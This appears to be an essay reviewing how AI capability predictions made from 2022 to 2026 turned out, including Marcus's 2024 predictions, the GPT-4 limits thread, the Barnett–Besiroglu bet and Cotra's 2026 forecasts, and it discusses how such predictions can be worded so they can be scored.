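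Benson-Tilsen doesn't think precise wording is a good standard. Courts, for example, rule on a defendant's intent without a definition of it precise enough to settle a bet, but they also have a jury and a date for the verdict. A skeptic could similarly bet that five named mathematicians will say, on a particular day, that AI hasn't produced many interesting concepts. Their answers would settle the bet even though "interesting" is vague.

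### Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, made seven short predictions about AI in 2024 and later said that all seven had come true. He asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote the opposite of each prediction and asked which version described the year better. If nobody would have claimed the opposite, the prediction wasn't very informative.

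| Marcus's prediction | The opposite | Habryka's score |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models as good as GPT-4 | Fewer than 7, or more than 10 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | A massive advance | 0 |
| Price wars | Companies rarely have to cut prices to compete | 1 |
| Very little "moat", or protection from competitors, for anyone | Leading companies can make a lot of money without worrying much about competitors | 0.8 |
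| No robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact | A robust solution | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Almost none, or among the fastest adoptions in US history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Very low or very high profits, or a very different number of companies sharing them | 0.1 |

The scores add up to 3.25 out of seven. Marcus called the review uncharitable, and several readers took his side on particular items.

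Habryka counted more than 20 models at the level of GPT-4, which was more than Marcus had predicted. Marcus answered that there had been very few when he wrote, and that people were surprised when he said there would be so many. But people in Habryka's circles had expected dozens. Another reader noted that Marcus would have been right if he had said "at least seven" with no upper limit. Whether his number was bold depended on whose expectations he was arguing against, which he hadn't specified.

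Marcus's prediction about GPT-5 was bold, because in January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would come out before 2025. It didn't. But Marcus had put this prediction in brackets after "no massive advance", and in December OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which Habryka considered a massive advance. One commenter suggested that Marcus could have correctly predicted that no AI released in 2024 would, mainly through more training on text, improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The added precision made the claim true, but it also left little to argue about, since the commenter said few people they knew would have disagreed with it.

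Readers even disagreed about whether there had been price wars. One doubted it because a ChatGPT subscription still cost $20 a month. Another replied that the same $20 now bought a much better product.

Habryka's test is a quick way to find empty predictions, but it doesn't set a prediction's threshold. "Among the fastest in US history" is not really the opposite of "modest", because adoption could have fallen between the two. Marcus said companies had only been trying AI out, which he didn't count as adoption. At the end of 2024, nobody could tell whether adoption would last.

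### What the wording has to settle

Grace (2016) shows how a few extra words can prevent arguments like these. Katja Grace wanted concrete tasks, close to existing projects, for a survey of AI researchers. A five-kilometer race between a robot and the best human runner was suitable, but a dance contest mixed too many skills. Several tasks include conditions. An AI playing StarCraft may make only about as many moves per second as a person could. An AI learning a new computer game may watch someone play it about five times and may train on other games, but not on that one. AI must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that are publishable in today's journals, so nobody can raise the standard later.

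A prediction can't be scored without a date. In July 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025). The proof came sixteen months later. Litt may still have been right about what was clear in July 2025, and he hadn't said how soon a proof would have to come to count as "on the horizon".

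A prediction needs a clearly defined event as well as a date. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a guess from the AI researcher known as Davidad that "the RSI loop on algorithms" will probably be closed by December 2026. RSI means recursive self-improvement, but people could disagree about when the loop counts as closed. Cotra's definition of nearly full automation is much clearer. It is met if progress would slow by less than 25% after the leading company fired its whole technical staff, though no company is likely to run that test.

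The wording should also specify which models count. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it months later, and some users believe the released version was a different model. A prediction about what AI "can do" by the end of 2024 should specify whether an announced but unreleased model counts. It should also make clear whether a single system must do all the tasks. One of Grace's readers pointed out that a single AI that can both describe videos and comment on song lyrics might arrive much later than two AIs that each do one of these.

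The harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, can make just as much difference. A harness written for one game can contain much of the skill needed to play it, so in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra allows only a generic harness for the predictions about games. If the AI has already trained on guides to the chosen game, Cotra replaces it with a similar game released later.

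Cotra also notes that a precise prediction needs a limit on what the AI may spend on computing. The limit usually matters little, because AI either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it far more cheaply than a person. For borderline cases, Cotra sets it at about what a human would be paid to do the task. One borderline case by August 2026 was organizing a child's birthday party, which Cotra thought AI might be able to do, but only with more setup and computing than anyone would want to pay for.

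Human help is easy to overlook. When OpenAI tried First Proof, a set of math research problems, at least one prompt suggested a particular style of argument and warned that the setup would need hard thought. Anthropic (2026) remarks that an AI solving a problem is enormously different from one carrying out a strategy that someone has hinted at.

A prediction also needs to specify how often the AI must succeed. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If the model solves one problem in twenty, each solution costs about $40,000 once failures are counted. An AI that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries, so a company that reports only its best attempt can make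 an unreliable system look capable. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated in March 2026 that AI could succeed half the time at certain easily checked software projects that would take a person between a month and several years. The estimate for 90% reliability was much lower.

Somebody also has to decide whether the prediction came true. Litt handled this well in a bet he made in March 2025 with Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize. As Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports, he bet that by 2030 AI wouldn't be able to write papers as good as the best few published in 2025, working on its own and at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt is the judge, which requires some trust from Besiroglu but lets them bet on quality without defining it. Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, so the bet made sense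 for him only if he was more than 75% sure. He has since said that he expects to lose.

A prediction is easier to judge if its vague words have at least a rough definition. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt says AI might soon settle some "mildly interesting" conjectures. By this he means that someone has stated the conjecture in print, at least one person was really interested in it, and ideally somebody has spent a few hours on it.

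A forecast's opponents can also define its terms. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI specific enough to test, then gives it about a 6% chance. But a forecaster can always say they meant something else, so it is better to agree on the wording before anyone knows the result.

### The dishwasher prediction, rewritten

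With a new deadline, a version of the dishwasher prediction from Yudkowsky's panel that people could score might read like this:

> By December 31, 2027, no robot that the public can buy or rent will be able to pass this test. The robot visits ten homes that its developer has never seen and unloads one full dishwasher in each. A resident may spend ten minutes showing it where things go. After that, nobody may control, correct or advise it, in the room or remotely. It may use any software that comes with the product, but nothing written for these kitchens. Rental and computing may cost at most $30 a load. To pass, the robot must put everything in the right place within an hour, without breaking anything, in at least nine of the ten homes. The developer gets one attempt. Both sides jointly choose three judges, who watch the recordings. If nobody runs the test, the judges decide whether the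 best robot available would probably have passed. Confidence: 90%.

Tau's rented cleaners wouldn't pass if people were still operating them remotely, nor would a polished demonstration in a company's own kitchen. The prediction also meets Habryka's test, because a robot company might well claim the opposite. But a capable robot could still fail because it cost $40 a load or wasn't on sale yet. A skeptic who cares only about what robots can do should drop the price limit and allow prototypes.

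## What happened to the limits named from 2022 to 2024?

Few predictions from these years had terms as detailed as those of the rewritten dishwasher test. But many included a level of confidence and either a model or a date, which is enough to score them roughly.

### Six limits for GPT-4

The LessWrong thread *What’s the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won’t be Able to Do* began in August 2022, seven months before OpenAI released GPT-4. Several participants came back in 2023 to test their answers. People rarely retest old limits on newer models, so the last column below is partly inferred from what those models can do on other tasks.

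| GPT-4 won't be able to... | Confidence | GPT-4 in 2023 | Best models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| play a new board game as well as an average beginner | 90% | Probably right | Probably wrong |
| contribute to the core work of AI research | 95% | No reported test | Wrong |
| recognize pictures made of typed characters | 85% | Mostly right | Probably wrong |
| write limericks that reliably rhyme and scan | 80% | Right, by the predictor's own count | Probably wrong |
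| reverse a short string of text | 65% | Wrong | Wrong |
| give today's date | 90%, then 80% | Wrong | Wrong |

The board game prediction required a game about as complex as chess that GPT-4 had never seen. Someone would have to invent or find one and explain the rules in words, with pictures if GPT-4 could read them. The prediction was that GPT-4 would play worse than an average person learning the game the same way, and would probably make illegal moves.

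Nobody in the thread ran that exact test, but GPT-4 did badly at much simpler games. In one, two players take turns removing either one pebble or two neighboring pebbles from a two-by-two grid, and whoever takes the last pebble wins. GPT-4 answered that the first player can always win, but the second player can. If the first player takes one pebble, the second takes the one diagonally opposite, leaving two that can't be taken together. If the first player takes two, the second takes the other two. GPT-4 could follow the rules of Wordle, a word-guessing game, but seemed to ignore the clues about which letters weren't in the word.

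One reader said it would be "insanely impressive" for an AI to learn a game like chess purely from conversation, and that this would probably convince them that a fast takeoff was very likely within five years. A 2026 AI agent could probably beat most beginners by writing a program that follows the rules and searches for good moves. The terms exclude only training on that specific task, so this is allowed, but it isn't quite what the reader had in mind.

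A participant called Omid made a similar prediction about a chess variant in which a pawn can move up to six squares on its first move. Omid was 70% sure that GPT-4 couldn't explain any non-obvious effect of this rule on strategy. This looks wrong, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4, pointed out that pawns could much more easily reach the far side and become stronger pieces. Omid was also 90% sure that no AI would beat a person at the variant within two years without training on it. A conventional chess program could probably have done so already with its pawn rule changed by a programmer, though Omid presumably meant AI that learns.

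The answer most relevant to foom was about AI research. Its author was 95% sure that if GPT-4 were asked for ten ideas for improving itself, an AI researcher would consider all ten very unlikely to work. Another participant thought this was overconfident, because GPT-4 could suggest one of the many obvious ideas in the research literature that nobody has tried only because they cost too much. In 2026, AI does part of the research at the companies that build it, so the claim is wrong for current models.

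The same author expected no "textbook takeoff" to begin that August, and none did. Another commenter explained that this was a safe prediction because an ability that a company has already announced and released to the public can't be what sets off a fast takeoff. Someone else pointed out that this reasoning holds only if a fast takeoff would lead to something close to extinction, leaving nobody to discuss it.

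The person who predicted that GPT-4 couldn't recognize pictures made of typed characters later estimated that it succeeded very roughly 20% of the time. It recognized simple shapes but nearly always failed on complicated ones. A commenter suggested converting the text to an image and having the model's vision component read it, which today's agents can do themselves.

The limerick prediction depended on the word "reliably". Its author was charmed by a limerick from Bing, but then ran more tests, found that the verses didn't always scan, and counted the prediction as correct.

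The text-reversal prediction failed as soon as people tested it. A few days before GPT-4's release, the person who made it still thought GPT-4 would probably fail on strings of about 100 characters. When Bing reversed whole sentences correctly, that person called the prediction "a miss".

The person who was 90% sure that GPT-4 couldn't give the date lowered their confidence to 80% after a reader pointed out that Google's LaMDA could already look things up online. OpenAI then included the date in the hidden instructions that GPT-4 receives before each conversation.

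If the six stated confidences were accurate, about five of these predictions should have held for GPT-4. Three or four did, which is fairly good, though the six are not a random sample of the thread.

Another prediction, given without a confidence level, was that GPT-4 would get the middle digits wrong when multiplying five-digit numbers. When someone asked it for 12,345 × 13,579, it answered 167,461,605 instead of 167,632,755, getting the middle digits wrong as predicted. But another user got the correct answer from GPT-4 by having it write out each step and check its work.

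In an earlier thread, *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, a commenter estimated from the scores of smaller models that accurate five-digit multiplication would take about 400 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 2,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. The estimate assumed that only the size of models would change and that they would still answer in one go. Another participant expected GPT-4 to fail at least 90% of the questions in school science books that require thought, such as whether you would weigh the same on the Sun as on Earth. GPT-4 answered such questions easily.

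### The bet against short timelines

*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, replied in April 2022 to a post that put the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Barnett is the foom skeptic who demanded a mechanism, and Besiroglu later took the optimistic side of the bet with Daniel Litt about mathematics papers.

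They listed seven milestones and bet that AI would reach at most one of them. They offered even odds for January 1, 2026, and 3-to-1 odds in their own favor for January 1, 2030. A reader called Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet and risked $1,500 to win $500.

The "least impressive" challenge asks for near-certain predictions, and these were less certain than that. At 3 to 1, the bet was worthwhile for Barnett and Besiroglu if they had a better than 25% chance of winning, and Barnett said when they made it that he would probably lose. Some readers thought that even odds on such hard milestones implied a belief that AGI was fairly near.

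One commenter, who worked with robots, was more skeptical than the two who offered the bet. The commenter answered "no in 2026, no in 2030" for most of the milestones, including these four:

| Milestone | Result | Was the commenter right? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Google passed 90% in May 2024 | No |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | No clear score, but AI now does very well in programming contests | No, in substance |
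| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | OpenAI and Google, July 2025 | No |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes, unloads the dishwasher and stacks the dishes in a cabinet, at nearly human speed | Nobody had shown this by January 2026 | Yes for 2026; 2030 is open |

When the bet began, the best published score on MATH was 6.9%, and people described the problems as very hard. In June 2022 Google's Minerva model scored over 50%. Barnett then downloaded the problems and realized he had relied on other people's descriptions and on examples picked for their difficulty. He later estimated that about 80% of the problems needed only routine methods. He also noticed the 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small, old model, because the researchers hadn't trained anything larger on the problems. Part of the apparent discontinuity was therefore due to how little effort had gone into the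 problems before.

The robotics commenter thought that 90% on MATH would need significantly better algorithms, unless people were allowed to help by writing careful prompts. Someone asked how much that view would shift if a model could write its own prompts. The commenter said it was close but still leaned toward no, because people put all their common sense and knowledge into a prompt. Models that reason at length before answering now do much of this work themselves.

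The programming milestone is harder to score. DeepMind's paper on AlphaCode, its programming system, showed that a program could pass all of the APPS tests for a problem and still be wrong, and researchers largely moved on to other tests. But progress was clearly faster than the commenter expected. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that o3 was rated above more than 99% of competitors on the programming site Codeforces.

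Barnett conceded both bets on March 16, 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out. He thought he would probably lose, and he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023, and both paid. At that point it wasn't clear that AI had reached any two of the milestones. For example, GPT-4 averaged 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but the bet required more than 80% in every subject. The MATH score in 2024 and the Olympiad medals in 2025 would have lost them both bets anyway.

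In a retrospective, Barnett said he was shocked by his poor reasoning about nearly every milestone, and surprised that so few people had taken the bet. The dishwashing robot was the only milestone he still considered a good choice. He moved his median date for AI radically transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047.

Losing the bet didn't change Barnett's mind about foom. He had chosen mostly benchmarks (standard tests of AI) because he thought that people who expected a fast takeoff and people who expected a slow one would both predict high scores before AGI. His loss was good evidence that he had underestimated the pace of progress, but because of that choice it was weak evidence about whether progress would suddenly accelerate.

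### Taylor's word puzzle

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who compiles yearly lists of AI predictions, made a prediction in 2023 about a much smaller task. The puzzle, as it appears in *2023 in AI predictions*, is to find a sequence of 20 words with exactly two places where the same word occurs twice in a row, and exactly two where the same word occurs three times in a row. Here is a solution:

> red red blue green green green sun moon moon cat dog dog dog tree fish bird lamp door cup shoe

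"Red" and "moon" each occur twice in a row, "green" and "dog" each occur three times in a row, and the other ten words each occur once. The doubles have to be separate from the triples, because if the first two words of "green green green" also counted as a double, no sequence could meet both conditions.

Taylor wouldn't have been surprised if AI could solve this exact puzzle by July 2025, but thought it would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. This was a better prediction than one about a single puzzle, because a company can easily train a model on a famous puzzle.

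Paul Christiano tried the puzzle on GPT-4. It first gave letters instead of words, then a sequence of only 18 words, and got the answer right once he pointed out each mistake. In another attempt it filled the gaps with made-up words such as "unique8". When he said only that he wasn't satisfied, it invented nonsensical explanations of what was wrong, but it corrected the answer as soon as he said that "unique8" isn't a word. Christiano thought more training in general competence, along with instructions to keep checking its work, would probably be enough to fix this.

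Another user claimed success after GPT-4 wrote a program to solve the puzzle. But a reader noticed that the program checked only for at least one double and one triple, while the puzzle requires exactly two of each.

Someone else then found a prompt that worked on this puzzle and a harder one with a three-by-three grid. Taylor tried the prompt on three problems that weren't online, and GPT-4 solved one. Keeping problems private is a good safeguard because nobody can train a model on them or adjust a prompt until it happens to work. Taylor wrote more private problems at Christiano's suggestion, bringing the total to seven.

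Christiano also found a harder problem that GPT-4 got wrong. The task is to fill a four-by-four grid with letters so that one row and one column each contain the same letter four times, a second column contains the same letter three times, and every other row and column has four different letters. One solution has the rows AAAA, ABCD, ABDE and ABEC. He gave a 70% chance that an AI agent would be able to solve it by the end of 2024.

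Taylor expected the best language model to solve fewer than four of eight problems by then, one public and the seven private ones. Christiano also gave a wild guess of 50% that, by the same date, Taylor would be unable, in an hour of trying, to come up with a problem that at least 5% of college graduates could solve within five minutes but the best public AI couldn't.

Christiano said ChatGPT's ability to pass for a person was at about the 85th percentile of what he had expected in 2018. Taylor said losing might mean language models were improving about 1.6 times as fast as expected in the short term. But losing wouldn't change Taylor's expectations about AGI much, because Taylor thought AGI would need many technologies besides language models.

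In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marked the July 2025 prediction "False" and attributed the error to underestimating progress in language models, "especially from reasoning models". That explanation fits how GPT-4 failed. GPT-4 could correct each mistake once someone pointed it out, and a reasoning model can look for its own mistakes before it answers. Taylor's verdict doesn't include results for the eight problems, so it doesn't settle the forecasts for the end of 2024.

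### Ocarina of Time by 2033

During the same exchange, Christiano asked Taylor for something hard that language models wouldn't do soon, short of carrying out research and development on their own. Taylor answered that AI probably wouldn't finish *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, a 1998 adventure game, by 2033 under these conditions:

- It may play Zelda games for less than 100 hours in total, including during training, though it may perhaps train on other games.
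- It may not read guides or watch other people play.
- It may not use bugs that greatly shorten the game.
- Nobody who knows the game well may give it advice or design rewards for it.

Taylor thought the difficulty would be planning and solving puzzles in an unfamiliar world without much time for trial and error. Christiano expected AI to manage the task before 2033. He guessed that developers would have a 25% chance of succeeding within two years if they made a serious effort immediately. But he doubted that anyone would try soon, because the task had no obvious economic value and seemed to require training a new language model without any text about Zelda.

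AI has since finished several other long games. In September 2026, OpenAI's model completed Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, without a walkthrough, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours*. The game paused whenever the model needed to think. Later that month, the same model won NetHack, a famously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt, according to Kenny's *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026). It was allowed to consult outside material, including the game's source code. In January, Kenny had believed that a person would have to build a careful harness for a model to win, but the model built its own.

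*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four AI agents given the single goal of defeating the dragon at the end of the game. The agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters, died 605 times and won after 27 hours. That is about 109 hours of play if each character's time counts separately, only slightly more than Taylor would allow for Zelda. The Decoder found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking could consistently solve a Zelda puzzle in which touching an object also changes the color of its neighbors.

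None of these results meets Taylor's conditions, because even a model that plays without a walkthrough was probably trained on text about such a famous game. But the results suggest that planning and puzzles are no longer the main obstacle, and Taylor's prediction could easily come true just because nobody trains a model without Zelda guides. Cotra's approach of using a similar game released after the model was trained would test the same ability much more cheaply.

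### Why some limits fell and others lasted

Most of the failed predictions were about short text or code tasks with easily checked answers. GPT-4 could often do the individual steps but lacked a tool, a piece of information or a chance to check its work. One participant in the GPT-4 thread complained that many of the replies were about jobs that ordinary software already did well. Developers could fix such weaknesses by connecting the model to that software. The people who named these limits had usually seen the current model fail but hadn't found a reason why the next one would fail too.

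The dishwasher prediction has lasted because a robot needs good hardware, experience with physical objects and a very low rate of accidents. The bet allowed errors in fewer than 1% of tests, and developers can't collect evidence of that reliability as quickly as they can grade a million math problems. The robotics commenter thought the speed limit was especially harsh, and would have expected success by 2030 if there were no speed limit and the developers knew in advance which dishwasher would be used.

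Other predictions may last because nobody runs the test. The bet's milestone for self-driving cars was fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, and it required Tesla to publish an error rate that included mistakes a human driver had prevented. Like the Zelda prediction, a prediction that AI will miss this milestone could hold for years without being much evidence of what AI can do.

Even a limit that lasts because the task is hard may not count against foom. The person who wrote and later retracted the post that prompted Barnett and Besiroglu's bet explained how AI could foom before it could drive. It would need to be extremely good at software engineering, but its understanding of the physical world could be little better than in 2022. A robot that still can't put away the dishes is therefore weak evidence that AI can't improve itself. The claim that GPT-4 would contribute nothing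 to AI research was much more relevant to whether AI can improve itself, but nobody in the thread reported testing it later.

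## What happened to the limits named for 2025 and 2026?

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published ten forecasts for the end of the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For each of five kinds of work, Cotra named a task that AI would probably be able to do by then and a harder one that it probably wouldn't. Cotra was about 80% sure of each forecast, and so expected about four of the five in each list to be right. The two lists together are a better test than a single limit, because a forecaster who expects too much of AI will tend to be wrong about the easier tasks, and one who expects too little will tend to be wrong about the harder ones.

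Cotra scored all ten in August, with a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. The table combines that review with later results. The deadline is December 31, so AI could still do any of the unfinished tasks in time.

| Task | Cotra's chance that AI can do it | Evidence as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon, or a similarly hard video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done by June |
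| Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear in August |
| Make a four-minute video with two characters and a fairly coherent plot, from one paragraph of instructions | 80% | Close in August |
| Make a two-hour visual novel (a story game with choices) as good as the trashiest ones that people buy | 80% | Probably possible by August |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done in July |
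| Win the card game Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player | 20% | Done only by a program trained for the game, if at all, which doesn't count |
| Organize a typical wedding with 100 guests | 20% | Far off in August |
| Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not done by August, but Cotra thought it might be by December |
| Make an original ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, as good as some of the best | 20% | Clearly not done by August |
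| Write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish | 20% | The results are good enough, but AI may not be able to write the paper |

### Games, parties and films

Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which is not far from a typical ten-year-old's time, according to Planned Obsolescence.

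Cotra thinks it is fairer to compare how much computation the two players use. By Cotra's rough figures, a child's brain does about 10^15 operations a second, and a leading model does perhaps 4 × 10^11 for each token, or piece of a word, that it processes. Fable would have to process 2,500 tokens a second to use as much computation as the child's brain. But this comparison leaves out the huge amount of computation used to train Fable, and the training data probably included a good deal about Pokémon.

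Slay the Spire 2 is a stricter test of learning. The game wasn't out yet in January, and Cotra chose it because a model would have had less chance to memorize advice about it. The AI may practice but can't be specially trained for the game. In August Cotra described the target as a top player with 50 hours of practice. The January version gave no number of hours, so the August version is easier to judge.

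By the August review, AI agents in the Agentic STS project had won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. They seemed to be using a harness built for the game, which Cotra's terms don't allow. General models have since become quite good at the series. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that within months, leading models went from barely beating Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. In October, *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ* (Fujiwara, 2026) described a study in which GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.1 and other models struggled late in the first game at its highest difficulty and died because they played too safely.

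*AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a specialized program, does far better. It uses a separate neural network for each of the sequel's characters. With some searching ahead, it wins 68–80% of runs at the highest difficulty, where players of all levels win 11–20% of the runs they upload. But each network learned from at least 1.3 billion decisions, over 7,000 times the 180,000 a person would make in 50 hours at one decision per second.

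Cotra wanted to know whether a general model could learn the game about as quickly as a person. There is some evidence that models are still weak at this. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. As of July, they showed little sign of learning from their mistakes.

The game-design forecasts are harder to judge because AI's work can look better than it is. A researcher at METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, had Claude Opus 4.6 make text-based copies of Slay the Spire and another card game, Balatro. The copies were mostly playable but somewhat broken. The researcher examined the Slay the Spire copy more closely in July and found further problems that only an experienced player might notice. A cheap two-hour visual novel could meet Cotra's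 standard despite flaws like these, but they would matter much more in a game that has to stay good for ten hours.

Several visual novels on sale in August were supposedly made almost entirely by AI. Cotra suspected that people had given the AI more than one paragraph of guidance for most of them, but thought that a good generic harness could probably meet the strict terms.

Fable thought AI had probably already organized a birthday party without anyone reporting it. Sol thought it probably hadn't, and Cotra leaned toward Sol's view. The lack of reports is stronger evidence that AI hasn't planned a wedding, because a company whose AI could plan one from start to finish would have every reason to advertise it. Cotra would also have heard about the first such wedding.

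Many startups offer to make short films from a prompt. But when Cotra asked the two models for the best examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Cotra concluded that the two film tasks were too similar, since making four coherent minutes may be most of the difficulty of making a ten-minute film.

By the August count, AI had at least arguably done three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Cotra felt that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than predicted, but the count gives only weak support for this. If an unfinished task had been equally likely to be completed on any day of the forecast period, Cotra's odds would imply about 3.1 easier tasks and 0.6 harder ones by August 13. But AI improves during the year, so more of the successes should come late, and three easier tasks and one harder one therefore look somewhat ahead of schedule.

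### Has AI written a mathematics paper from scratch?

"From scratch" could mean that AI has to choose the question, find the answer, write the paper, or do all of these. When Cotra announced that the mathematics prediction had failed, several people replied that AI agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves. Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, so considered the limit "beaten in spirit", but thought AI's writing was poor enough that the prediction, read literally, might still hold at the end of the year.

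The perfect Olympiad scores in July settle the easier mathematics task but have little bearing on this one. Multiple AI systems scored 42 out of 42, which only seven of the 666 human contestants managed, according to NDTV. Olympiad problems are very hard, but contestants know that a fairly short solution exists. Someone has also already solved the problems, so nobody would publish an answer to one as research.

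The unit distance result in May was real research. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Erdős supplied the question, but mathematicians wouldn't discount a human author's work for that reason. The result was good enough for a top journal, though the mathematicians' check doesn't show whether the model could have written an acceptable paper on its own.

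The matrix multiplication result in November comes closer to meeting Cotra's terms. The usual way to multiply two matrices, or square tables of numbers, takes about n³ steps if each has n rows, so doubling n means eight times as much work. Decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true limit to be 2. Andreas Maier reported that OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof that the limit is exactly 9/4, which means that doubling n for very large matrices takes about 4.8 times as much work.

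OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. The November paper adds the proof that no method can do better. Many experts expected a different answer, so the AI did more than fill in the details of something they already believed. A top conference in theoretical computer science would publish such a result. It is still uncertain whether AI, without a person's help, could also write a paper that reviewers would accept.

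The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also in November, is a greater achievement but a weaker example of work from scratch, because Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released it, said he guided the approach until Claude got ahead of him near the end. The first version was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, too long for any journal to print. A 76,000-line version followed five days later.

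Someone who bet on Cotra's exact wording could still argue that AI hasn't met it, but only because of who did the explaining and how much guidance the AI had. The bet isn't reasonable evidence that AI can't do publishable mathematics.

### How fast can a low score rise?

Cotra had also predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest time horizon METR had reported for software tasks would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, up from about five hours for the previous model. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. But Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once in six attempts, and four of them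 every time. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

Part of the problem was choosing which trend to extend. Starting from five hours, the average pace since 2019 would give about 16 hours after a year, the pace since 2024 about 43, and the pace during 2025 alone about 54. Cotra had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, then raised the answer slightly. Cotra later thought the most recent year would have been a better guide, though even that gives only about half the revised forecast.

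Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen even faster. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025. It gives AI agents freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October 2025, a prediction that no AI would reach 25% by the end of 2026 would have looked very safe.

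A score like this can rise quickly without a sudden change in ability, because a project that is mostly right still fails. Suppose each project has ten parts, the AI must get all of them right, and its success on each part is independent of the others. An AI that gets each part right 69% of the time will complete about 2.5% of projects, while one that gets each part right 91.5% of the time will complete about 41%. Real projects aren't this simple, but the example shows how a moderate improvement in reliability can raise the score a lot.

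The same arithmetic may explain why the wedding is so much harder than the party. If a wedding has 30 such parts, an AI that gets each right 91.5% of the time will succeed only about 7% of the time. It would need nearly 98% to succeed half the time. So the wedding could look far out of reach until shortly before AI can do it.

Cotra discussed a related possibility for software, that large projects may be bundles of smaller jobs, much as a test with a hundred easy questions is a hundred short tasks. If so, an AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to do a project of any length by dividing it among many copies of itself. Its ability, measured in hours, would then rise sharply even if the AI had improved only slightly. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding how the parts fit together. Dividing a six-month project well enough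 that no one needs that understanding might take two months.

Cotra didn't think the early successes should automatically raise the odds of more extreme events, such as fully automated AI research, which had been given a 10% chance in January. But in November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treated new evidence from inside Anthropic as a much more important reason to expect such events soon.

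### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus also has a bet that runs until the end of 2027. He agreed on the terms in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier. They chose ten tasks and divided them into three levels of difficulty.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same with a new novel; write engaging, accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
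| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

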